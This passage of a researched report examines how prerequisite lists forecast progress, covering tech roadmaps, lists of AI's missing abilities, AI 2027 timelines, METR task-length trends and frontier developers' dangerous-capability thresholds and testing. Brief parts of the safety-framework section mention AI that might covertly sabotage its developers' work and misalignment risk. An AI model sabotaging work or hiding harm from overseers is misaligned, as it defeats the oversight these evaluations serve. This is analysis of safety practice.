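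But money and scientific maturity do not fully explain the differences within each field. Chip makers had the same money and science for feature size and clock speed, yet feature size ran ahead of schedule and clock speed stalled. NIF ran late despite ample money, while the neutron source was delayed by a lack of money, not of science. Money and maturity therefore both matter, but neither accounts for all the errors. Maturity also overlaps with one of the mechanisms above, since "immature science" largely means a knowledge gap that money cannot close quickly.

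Four cases cannot show how much each factor contributes. Funding, paying customers and mature science can each be present or absent, which gives eight possible combinations. Chips had all three. Genomics had funding and fairly mature science but few customers at first. Fusion and emulation had none of the three, so the four cases cover only three combinations, or four if NIF counts separately as funding alone. No case combined paying customers with immature science, for example. Several mechanisms can also operate at once, as at ITER, which had parts that did not fit, misleading milestones and a shortage of money.

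### What the lists did well

The lists were most reliable as inventories, particularly in chips and fusion. Newcomers can use them to decide what to study, and critics can dispute specific items.

The lists also helped specialists work together. The 1992 chip planners set a target for the cost of processing each square centimetre of silicon and divided it among the steps, allotting 35% to lithography and 5% to measurement. Each group could then see when its preferred solution would make the whole chip too expensive. Spencer and Seidel consider a stronger culture of cooperation one of the roadmap's most significant results in the United States, and this benefit did not depend on the roadmap's dates being right.

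A list can help direct attention even when its dates are wrong. Van Slyke ran one project network under three assumptions about how task times vary around their estimates. The average completion times were 67, 72 and 78, but the same tasks were the most likely to be critical in every version. All three versions used the same list of tasks, so comparing them could not have revealed a missing one.

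## How have lists of what AI still lacks held up?

Researchers have often listed the abilities that machines would need before they could think as flexibly as people. Four well-known lists from 2017 to 2022 contain 17 items, and by late 2026 AI systems had acquired or worked around ten. Five are still missing, most of which involve learning from little experience or acting in the physical world, and two are too vague to score. The researchers identified real weaknesses but misjudged how far AI could get without fixing them.

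### Four lists

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) named six ingredients of human thought that neural networks lacked. Infants seem to have two early: a sense of how objects move and a sense of what other people want. Three concern learning: building new ideas from familiar parts, modelling causes, and using past learning to learn faster. The sixth is thinking fast without losing the ability to plan. The paper illustrated the gap with the video game Frostbite, where a leading program with about 924 hours of practice scored less than a tenth as well as a professional tester with two hours.

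The computer scientist Stuart Russell listed four missing breakthroughs in *Human Compatible* (2019): language and common sense, cumulative learning of concepts and theories, the discovery of useful high-level actions, and the management of one's own thinking. He refused to predict when they would come, and gave an example from physics to explain why. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms, and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day.

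In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for systems that combine neural networks with symbolic software, hold a large store of abstract causal knowledge, reason with it, and keep an internal model of the situation at hand. Marcus had given OpenAI's GPT-2 a puzzle in which six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join. GPT-2's answer was seventeen frogs.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, posed three challenges in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). Machines had to learn about the world largely by watching it, to reason and plan in ways compatible with gradient-based learning (the standard method of training neural networks), and to represent what they perceive and plan at several levels of detail.

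### The items in late 2026

In this table, "solved" means that AI systems now have the ability, and "bypassed" means that they get the results in a way the author did not propose. As with brain emulation, no one can yet confirm that any item is necessary.

| List | Item | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | Intuitive physics | Still missing | Models explain everyday physics in words, but robots remain slow and clumsy |
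| Lake | Intuitive psychology | Bypassed | Models infer beliefs and wishes from patterns in text |
| Lake | New ideas from familiar parts | Bypassed | Large networks do this without the structured programs Lake favoured |
| Lake | Causal models | Too vague | Models answer causal questions, but nobody agrees what would prove they have such a model |
| Lake | Learning to learn | Still missing | People still master unfamiliar video games much faster |
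| Lake | Thinking fast | Bypassed | Models answer at once or reason at length, as the task requires |
| Russell | Language and common sense | Solved | Lapses remain, but no longer prevent ordinary use |
| Russell | Cumulative learning of concepts and theories | Still missing | Models prove theorems but have founded no new fields |
| Russell | Discovering high-level actions | Bypassed | Agents write out plans for long software jobs in words |
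| Russell | Managing one's own thinking | Solved | Models notice dead ends and change approach |
| Marcus | Neural networks joined to symbolic software | Bypassed | Models run ordinary programs as outside tools |
| Marcus | Store of causal knowledge | Bypassed | Training on huge amounts of text supplied the knowledge |
| Marcus | Reasoning | Solved | Models prove major open theorems |
| Marcus | Internal models of a situation | Too vague | No agreed test separates such a model from good guesses |
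| LeCun | Learning by watching | Still missing | Models still learn mainly from text and graded practice |
| LeCun | Reasoning compatible with gradient-based learning | Solved | Developers train models to reason by this method |
| LeCun | Perception and plans at several levels | Still missing | Agents manage long jobs on a computer but not long physical ones |

Some of these scores are debatable. Marcus can fairly claim that a language model running a calculator or a proof checker is the hybrid his 2020 paper proposed. But he wanted symbols to be part of the system's design, whereas developers mostly gave a trained network access to existing software. LeCun's second challenge counts as solved only if its wording is taken literally. His paper proposed that a machine plan by searching a learned model of the world, and today's leading models do not reason that way.

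None of the four authors listed more computing power or better training data, which produced much of the progress. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, by the podcaster Patel (2026), describes a study that compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Most of that improvement came from filtering data and generating artificial examples.

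### Real gaps or needless ones?

Defenders of the lists can point out that the same complaint recurs. Lake and colleagues, Russell and LeCun all wanted machines that learn efficiently and build on what they have learned, and Patel still counts speed at unfamiliar video games among the main differences between people and AI. Progress has also been fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, because developers can then train a model on millions of graded attempts. Such training is much harder when success is slow to confirm or hard to define.

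Recent tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, fit this argument. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

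The case against the lists begins with mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a major open mathematical problem in about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). OpenAI's models solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities.

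The reply shows that a missing ability can matter less than its name suggests, because many valuable results do not need it, but it does not show that Ord's gap is unreal. The list-makers have been right about what remains difficult, while their critics have been right about how much those difficulties would prevent. Someone who used Marcus's list in 2020 to predict when AI might do important mathematics would have expected it only after design changes that have not happened.

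### Patel on learning at work

In June 2025, a year and a half before that essay, Patel described a bottleneck of this kind on the Dwarkesh Podcast website. Patel argued that large language models were held back mainly by the lack of continual learning, the ability to keep getting better at a job by doing it. A model could pick up a user's taste during a session, but it lost most of this when the session ended.

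Patel compared the situation to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes. No student would learn to play that way, however good the notes became. Patel had also spent more than 100 hours building AI tools for the podcast, but rated them five out of ten at simple jobs such as tidying transcripts and still paid people to do that work. Patel thought that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

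Patel gave even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing invoices. Patel gave the same odds that by 2032 it would learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar work, so that after six months an AI video editor would understand the show as well as a human editor would.

An *AI 2027* co-author, who had helped write that scenario of very rapid AI progress, replied that the two seriously disagreed only about continual learning, which the co-author gave a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. The co-author argued that research would speed up once AI could do the programming at an AI company, and that an advance that seemed due in 2032 might then come within months.

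The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that learning on the job was not usually what held AI back. On programming tasks that took a person three hours, models in mid-2025 typically failed because they were confused or worked badly on their own. Greenblatt traced the learning problem to two measurable shortfalls: models were worse than people at judging their own work, and they learned less from each example. Models were improving at both, and Greenblatt expected AI to automate AI research fully before it could learn as efficiently as the best people.

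In December 2025 Patel was still cautious, writing on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that companies would probably release something called continual learning within a year, but that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. By November 2026 Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel kept continual learning on the list of prerequisites but no longer thought it was the binding bottleneck. In the reply to objections later that month, Patel still said that models lack basic learning abilities, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". But Patel now thought AI could automate AI research without learning on the job, because the research resembles mathematics in that an experiment soon shows whether a training method works better. The automated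 researchers would then find out how to make AI learn.

Part of the evidence was a METR study of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR concluded that progress there on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

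Others who looked at similar evidence were less convinced. One of Patel's readers objected that somebody has to define a good measure of progress before AI can improve on it, and that defining it is most of the work. Patel answered that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects AI to become superhuman at the engineering side of research within a few years, but does not expect this to make models dramatically different in nature.

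Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave the longest timeline in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil put the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at 10–20%, and had a median of 2040 for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, put the chance of AI surpassing every expert by then above 50%. The two largely agree on what models can do now but disagree about what will limit progress. Erdil doubts that automated researchers could make many years of progress with a fixed supply of computing power and real-world data, while Kokotajlo expects limits such as the need for huge amounts of data to disappear once research speeds up.

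### Adding up the gaps

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described AI taking over AI research during 2027, which they considered the most likely year, though their median dates were later. One of the forecasts behind the scenario, Lifland and Jurkovic's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), used an explicit list of prerequisites to estimate when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder". They defined this as an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast, and that the company can run as 30 copies per human engineer on 5% of its computing power.

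Lifland and Jurkovic started from RE-Bench, a set of AI engineering tasks that human experts have also attempted. Experts typically scored 0.66 after eight hours, and the best model in early 2025 scored about 0.6. They defined saturation, the point where the benchmark stops being useful, as a score of 1.5, roughly the level of the best human. They fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores and projected saturation in 2026.

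A model that saturates RE-Bench still could not replace an engineer, because the benchmark's tasks are short, self-contained and automatically scored. So the forecasters listed the remaining gaps and estimated how many months each would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | Two forecasters from FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
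| Large, complicated code bases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made tests or clear instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Gaps missing from the list | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians, in months | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Each milestone includes all the earlier ones, so the times are added together. In Sandberg's model of brain emulation, the prerequisites instead advanced side by side, and the slowest one set the date. Counting from mid-2026, Lifland's 42.5 months would end at about the start of 2030. The full simulation gave a median of 2028, partly because it assumed that AI would speed up the research. Jurkovic's median was 2027 and FutureSearch's was 2032. All of them were very unsure. For example, Lifland's 80% range for closing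 the gap in working without tests ran from 0.8 to 45 months.

The method's best feature is the last gap in the table, which sets aside time for prerequisites the list omits. Few of the older roadmaps did this. But the forecasters had little to base the figure on, because people tend to discover new gaps only after machines have crossed the known ones. Their estimates differ nearly fivefold.

The starting point has a weakness too. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. If models saturate a benchmark early but this is weak evidence that they can do real work, most of the forecast depends on guesses about the remaining gaps. So far the FutureSearch forecasters seem closest to right about where the difficulty lies. They allowed the most time for models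 to learn to work without ready-made feedback, and METR found in November 2026 that models were weakest at judgment.

### Grading the scenario

The most thorough grading of *AI 2027* comes from people who wrote it. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a change that the scenario fits into 12 months would take about 18. With more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to 75% in July, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70–90%.

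| Measure | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| First AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |

The overall grade depends on how the measures are averaged and which prediction is used. The original graph of task length contained an error. Actual progress was 66% of the pace on that graph, but 104% of the pace in a central run of the model behind it.

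There is less outside evidence. The research institute Epoch AI found that participants in a separate forecasting survey were also too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, expecting 88% by the end of 2025 when the result was 81%. Todd ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period, but takes the 70–90% figure from the team that wrote it. Todd did check the revenue prediction independently and found it too cautious.

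In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, using METR's study of Anthropic, that AI was making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If so, reality was five months ahead of the scenario on its most important measure, which they had judged to be behind schedule earlier in the year. Less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a chance of under 4% to this much acceleration by November. The five-month lead is uncertain, because METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

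These grades cover benchmark scores, money, computing power and research speed, but not the months assigned to each gap, so the list is still largely ungraded.

### METR's trend in task length

METR forecasts AI progress without a list of what AI still lacks. Its staff time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then have AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025.

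By Lifland and Jurkovic's reading of METR's data, horizons had doubled about every 7 months since 2019 and about every 3.5 months since 2024. Thirteen months after March 2025, the slower trend gives

15 × 2^(13/7) ≈ 54 minutes,

and the faster one gives

15 × 2^(13/3.5) ≈ 197 minutes, or 3.3 hours.

According to Todd, the best model reached about 3 hours in April 2026, which most forecasters had not expected until the end of the year. The comparison is rough because METR revised its tasks in January. Still, the recent trend predicted this very well, while the longer and apparently safer trend was off by a factor of more than three. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead shortened their estimates of the doubling time to 4 and 4.5 months (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

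Forecasting a date from a trend also requires choosing the level that counts as success. Lifland's median estimate of the horizon required for a superhuman coder was 10 years on tasks like METR's, and Jurkovic's was a month and a half. In working hours, these are about 80,000 and 1,000 times the 15-minute starting point, or 16 and 10 doublings. At a steady 4.5 months per doubling, reaching Lifland's threshold would take about six years from that point, and reaching Jurkovic's less than four. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues doubted that any finite horizon would correspond to full automation of coding, and they also began to use company revenue and the measured speed-up of programmers.

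METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In the full title of its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR (2026) also evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and found a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

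### Whole jobs

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on complete jobs instead of separate skills. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had done for pay, including animations, building plans, video games and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours. An agent gets the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human reviewers compare it with the freelancer's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The score is the share of projects that pass.

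In October 2025 the best agent passed 2.5%, although models at the time already did well on tests of coding, writing and reasoning. Agents often delivered incomplete work, damaged files or amateurish designs. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, and about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*).

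A jump in pass rate from 2.5% to 41.3% does not require an equally large jump in each skill. Suppose a project has ten steps, all of which must go right, and each has the same independent chance of success. A pass rate of 2.5% then corresponds to 69% reliability per step, because 0.69¹⁰ ≈ 0.025, and a pass rate of 41.3% corresponds to about 92%. On this simple model, an agent that gets two-thirds of the steps right completes almost no projects, and steady improvement in the steps produces a sudden rise in completed projects.

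The index leaves out projects that require teamwork or discussion with the client, and every project starts afresh. An agent could therefore score 100% without the ability Patel found lacking in 2025, which was to become a better colleague over six months. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

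## How are dangerous AI capabilities turned into checklists?

AI developers identify the abilities that would make a model dangerous. Like roadmap planners, they work backward from an outcome. For example, they work out what someone would need for a biological attack, then watch for a model that supplies it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use this method and leave the final decision to their own managers, but they set different thresholds and attach different consequences to them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such policies.

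### From a feared harm to a threshold

A developer first chooses which harms to cover. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger qualifies only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Requiring measurability is practical, but it leaves dangers that nobody can measure yet without a threshold.

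Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) bases its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons on a specific scenario, in which a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs causes an event at least as bad as COVID-19. The team would have to complete every step from designing a weapon to releasing it. Anthropic considers scarce expertise the main barrier today, since such a team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model therefore reaches the threshold if it could take the specialist's place.

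This threshold assumes that the lack of a specialist is what most limits an attack. If hands-on laboratory skill is the harder part, a model could meet the threshold by replacing the specialist without making an attack much more likely. A model could also make an attack more likely in some other way and stay below the threshold, if the team could manage without a specialist.

Testers also have to choose a baseline for measuring how much a model helps. Anthropic's baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and OpenAI's lower biology threshold uses the tools of 2021. A fixed baseline matters because small gains compound. Suppose each of five model generations makes an amateur 1.3 times as likely to succeed as the one before. Each increase looks small, but after five generations success is 1.3⁵ ≈ 3.7 times as likely as at the baseline.

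Finally, developers want to act before a model reaches the threshold, because models keep improving between tests. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set a numerical margin. Staff were to test models after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), and to leave a sixfold margin below the threshold. Anthropic's current policy illustrates normal progress with effective compute that grows ninefold a year. At that rate, a sixfold margin lasts

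12 × log 6 / log 9 ≈ 10 months.

If AI doubles the pace, so that two years' progress takes one, effective compute grows 81-fold a year and the same margin lasts 5 months.

Anthropic dropped the fixed margin in 2024. It acknowledged on its policy page that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish the margin, and that its techniques could not predict the margin with confidence. Google DeepMind (2025) relies on early-warning tests and applies some safeguards before a model reaches a threshold.

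### Bottlenecks in a cyberattack

Cyberattacks leave more records than biological ones, so researchers can use data as well as expert opinion to find bottlenecks. For *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), a Google DeepMind team studied more than 12,000 cases in which people had used or tried to use AI in attacks. It then chose seven typical attack chains, each a sequence of phases that an attacker has to complete. Using data and interviews with experts, the team identified the phases that required the most time, money or skill from attackers. It also wrote 50 test challenges covering various phases.

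The length of each phase matters because a model that speeds up a short phase barely helps an attacker. Suppose an attack takes 100 hours of skilled work, including one phase of 60 hours and another of 10. A model that does the 10-hour phase instantly saves 10% of the work, while a model that halves the 60-hour phase saves 30%. A developer who only counted the phases each model could complete would rate the first model as more dangerous. The bottleneck also moves, as it did in GAO's house. Once the 60-hour phase takes 5 hours, the other 40 hours are the main obstacle, and the developer has to repeat the analysis.

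Bottlenecks are useful to defenders too, because an attacker who is struggling with a hard phase is easier to stop there.

Misuse records and expert judgment both have limits. The records cover only the models available at the time, and they show where attackers found AI convenient, which may not be where they most needed help. Experts judge difficulty by what is hard for people, so they can miss a bypass that human attackers dismissed as too tedious but a model might use.

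### Three frameworks compared

The newest safety frameworks are Anthropic's version 3.4 (July 2026), OpenAI's version 2 (April 2025) and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026). OpenAI is rewriting its framework because models are approaching or reaching its highest thresholds, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August. In November, OpenAI still rated its GPT-6.2 models on the existing scale of High and Critical, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

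The table paraphrases the thresholds. For Google DeepMind it gives the "critical capability levels" as worded in September 2025.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | High: gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Helps groups with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale |
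| New biological or chemical weapons | Replaces a scarce specialist on a well-funded team | Critical: lets an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people | No separate level |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High: removes bottlenecks to attacking on a large scale. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale |
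| AI research | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | High: equals giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automates AI research | Substantially speeds up AI progress, or could replace any Google team working on AI at similar cost |

Google DeepMind's wording requires the most judgment, because someone has to estimate how much harm a model would add and whether that harm is severe. OpenAI's is more concrete, particularly for cyberattacks. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so a model that was very good at hacking would not trigger any requirement in its table, although the company can still act.

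In version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" in some fields and merged AI research with misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the tracked levels as an improvement.

Anthropic has had trouble defining its AI research threshold. In April 2026 it clarified that "double" in the threshold refers to the rate of AI progress, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold does not apply if AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes. A doubling counts if Anthropic expects it, even before observing it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how the company declared the threshold met on that basis in November.

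The developers also differ on what counts as evidence. OpenAI starts with automated tests, with warning scores that staff set in advance, then does slower work such as expert reviews and laboratory studies. In 2024, Anthropic stopped committing to fixed tests because they could miss new risks or set off false alarms. It now requires a reasoned case about the risk, which can draw on any relevant evidence. This avoids relying on an outdated test but makes it harder for outsiders to tell what result would have changed the company's conclusion.

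### Who decides, and what follows

At OpenAI, an internal group makes recommendations, leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the "responsible scaling officer" decide. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company, must approve a risk report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on other developers' models posing similar risks. Google DeepMind also relies on internal judgment, and the outside analysis of version 3.1 calls its new governance section thin.

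Outsiders can examine some of these decisions but cannot overrule them. Anthropic must obtain an outside review if a model crosses the AI research threshold and the public version of its risk report omits important information. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that the company has also begun working with evaluators who have employee-like access.

Under OpenAI's framework, a High rating requires safeguards before release, and a Critical rating also requires them during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that this isn't much of a commitment because the framework doesn't state how sure the company must be that the safeguards work.

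GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic had previously committed to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if one developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, when it is clearly ahead and lacks a strong argument that the risk is contained, or when all its competitors have strong safety measures and its own are weaker.

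The policy also leaves Anthropic free to pause for any other reason. On 30 November, its chief executive announced that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

### Ruling an ability out

Testers can show that a model has an ability by watching it succeed, but showing that it lacks one is harder because a failure may only mean that they tested it badly. Anthropic found in 2024 that some of its tests had omitted basic ways of improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason in writing or taking the best of several answers.

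Repeated failures are weaker evidence of inability than they seem. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 36% chance of failing 20 tests in a row (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). An attacker who could try 100 times with that model would almost certainly succeed at least once. This matters most in computing, where a failed attempt may take almost no time or money, whereas each attempt in a laboratory can take weeks.

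The quickest way to argue that a model is safe is to find one necessary stage of an attack that it cannot help with. If an attack has five necessary stages and an attacker using the model has at most a 2% chance of completing a particular one, the whole attack has at most a 2% chance of succeeding, however much the model helps with the other four. To show that the attack is feasible, testers would need evidence that an attacker could complete all five stages and combine them. A developer therefore has reason to base its safety case on whichever prerequisite is most clearly missing.

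In its policy, Anthropic expects that an early safety case for AI systems that might sabotage their developers' work may "rely heavily on capability limitations". The first of eight claims about this danger in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Anthropic says one limitation of its case is that it may have underestimated these abilities.

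An argument that depends on one missing ability fails if attackers can bypass that stage or hire someone to do it. It can also fail quickly, because evidence about the other four stages offers no reassurance once a new model masters the missing one. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, based on expert assessments and a few days of test results, the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, an upcoming model. The company paused work on Astra, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating in September.

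Evaluators may conclude that a model has an ability, that it lacks it, or that they cannot rule it out. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its AI research threshold at the time, but said that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed it was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. A developer has to decide in advance how to treat such cases, or different managers will interpret the threshold differently.

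### Component tests, end-to-end tests and uplift studies

Component tests examine one skill at a time. They are the cheapest kind of test, and testers can repeat them on every new model. SecureBio, an outside group that tests models for biological risks, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio tested versions with different safeguards switched off, because a model that refuses to answer may still be able to answer.

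Old questions can leak into a model's training data, so testers need new ones. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test in which the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI used 21 unpublished results from seven academics. The main weakness of testing skills separately is that a model may pass every test and still be unable to combine the skills. The model may also help with a stage that nobody thought to test.

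End-to-end tests cover the whole task, so they catch problems with combining the steps. They cost more because testers must build a realistic setting and, for weapons, replace the dangerous parts with harmless ones. Turner describes an end-to-end test by Sequitur Research that measured how much of a laboratory workflow the model could carry out by itself. The work was simulated and involved only harmless organisms, so the result is weak evidence about physical skill at the bench.

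An end-to-end score can also hide progress. As with the ten-step freelance projects, the completion rate stays near zero until each step is fairly reliable, so a developer who watched only that rate would get little warning.

Uplift studies compare people who have AI help with people who do not. They are the most direct way to test whether a model has crossed a threshold for helping amateurs, but they are slow and need many participants. If 5% of people succeed without AI and 15% with it, researchers need about 140 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If AI raises success only to 10%, they need about 430. A small study that finds no clear effect may have missed a doubling of the success rate. Volunteers may also use the model less skilfully than a determined attacker, and the developer may have released a stronger model by the time the study ends.

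None of these tests directly measures whether AI progress has doubled. For that, Anthropic has to study its own pace of research and estimate how fast that research would have gone without AI.

### Why these checklists should err on the early side

Chip and fusion planners wanted to complete their lists, whereas AI developers use checklists to notice a danger early enough to act. This changes which mistakes are serious. Chip customers were not harmed when the industry advanced without a listed breakthrough, but a developer can end up watching for the wrong sign if an AI becomes dangerous without a listed capability.

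The two kinds of error also have very different costs. Suppose that missing a real danger is 50 times as costly as a false alarm. The developer should then act whenever

p × 50 > (1 − p) × 1,

where p is the chance that the model is dangerous. That means acting at any chance above about 2%, long before the evidence would convince a sceptic. A false alarm still has costs, since it can delay useful products and make staff less likely to heed the next warning.

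AI research is an unusual case because developers are trying to automate it. Automating it would be a commercial success and also a reason for new safeguards. The managers who decide whether a model has crossed the threshold also run the company that would benefit.

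## Have the checklists for dangerous AI capabilities given timely warning?

The checklists have sometimes given timely warning, but seldom through their thresholds. An AI model passed a virology milestone more than five years before most experts expected it, yet beginners with access to that model and competing models did no better in a laboratory than beginners without them. The biggest recorded jump in hacking ability came from an Anthropic model, and Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking. Anthropic's best tests of AI research ability stopped distinguishing between its models before the company declared its AI research threshold met.

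### A virology milestone reached in 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Each estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then said how their estimate would change in 13 scenarios in which AI gained a new ability.

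In one scenario, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3% overall and at 1.5% if AI did so. Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030.

The institute then worked with SecureBio to check existing models. By April 2025, only months after the survey, OpenAI's o3 matched a group of top virologists. It scored about 44% on the whole test, while virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions chosen to suit their specialties.

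A government that had relied on the experts' dates would have scheduled its precautions for about 2030. The error matters because the experts thought precautions would work. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a flu virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if models were also protected against users who trick them into answering and the law required DNA manufacturers to screen customers and orders.

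### The trial with 153 beginners

The survey could not show whether a model that passes the test makes its users more capable. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models, which included o3, ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

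The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

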